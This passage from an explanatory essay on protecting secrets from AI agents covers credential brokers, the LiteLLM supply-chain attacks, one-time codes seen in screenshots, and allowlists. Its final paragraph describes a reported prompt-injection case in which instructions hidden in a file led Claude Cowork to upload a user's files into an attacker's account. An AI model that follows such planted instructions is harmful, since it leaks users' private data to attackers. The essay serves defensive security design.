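One broker may hold the keys for hundreds of agents. Hartman rates a break-in at the broker as a critical threat because the broker must have the real credential in memory at least briefly. Hartman's main example of the danger is LiteLLM, which does much the same job as a broker because companies store their keys for many AI providers in it.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a site where programmers get shared Python code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious versions searched each computer where they ran for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an API token exposed through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used for security scanning.

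Estimates of the damage count different things. Hartman's figure is about 500,000 corporate identities, while Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that more than 2,500 organisations may have lost credentials.

The March attack is weaker evidence against brokers than it seems. The malware searched the whole computer, so it would have worked inside any popular package. Customers who ran the gateway from LiteLLM's official Docker image weren't affected.

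The October attack is a better example. This time LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version, and the official Docker images were infected too. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the malware also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database. Martin cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. The attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the release.

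Giving each agent its own copy of the keys would avoid storing them all in one place, but any of those agents might then reveal a key to someone who sends it a persuasive email. An attacker needs a software flaw or a stolen credential to get keys from a well-isolated broker. The owner can reduce the risk by storing restricted keys in the broker and choosing well-tested software. Anthropic found that widely used isolation tools held up in its products, while a proxy it had written itself failed.

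### Secrets the model has to read

A broker helps only if the model can do its job without knowing the secret. An assistant that books medical appointments can write `$PHONE` and let the broker fill in the patient's phone number, but it has to know something about the patient's complaint. A different complaint should lead to a different booking, so noninterference, which requires that the secret not affect the output, is the wrong goal here.

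The owner can still limit what the model learns. If a form sorts complaints into eight specialties before the assistant starts, the model receives at most three bits about the complaint. But the assistant will then choose badly for a patient whose problem fits none of the eight.

A login code shown on screen is harder to hide from an agent than a stored password. An agent that works from screenshots reads the code as soon as it appears, and the image goes to the company running the model. A broker that handles only network requests can't prevent this. If the agent only needs to copy the code into a box, ordinary software could do that instead and cover the code in the screenshot. Otherwise, the main protection is that such codes usually work once and expire quickly. That helps against someone who finds the code in a log the next day, but not against an attacker who controls the agent and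 can use the code immediately.

Coding agents have a similar problem with configuration files, which often mix keys with settings the agent needs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that letting the agent read these files allows an attacker to exploit them through injected text, while blocking access prevents some ordinary work. OpenClaw lets the owner separate protected secrets from values the agent may read, and warns that the agent can print, send or save any of the readable values.

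Once the model has read a secret, the owner can still restrict where the agent sends data. This requires a separate rule, because a broker that guards a key may not restrict requests that don't use the key. OpenClaw's optional list of permitted sites doesn't restrict programs that bypass its proxy and connect directly. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Tag is stricter because every request has to go through a proxy.

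Even a strict list of permitted sites can let secrets out through one of them. Anthropic received a report of such an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, which must be able to contact Anthropic's servers. Instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload the user's other files to those servers using the attacker's API key, which put them in the attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers that don't carry the session's own token. This works because the proxy can detect the wrong account. A proxy would have much more trouble detecting that a medical assistant had put one patient's diagnosis in the notes for another patient's appointment.
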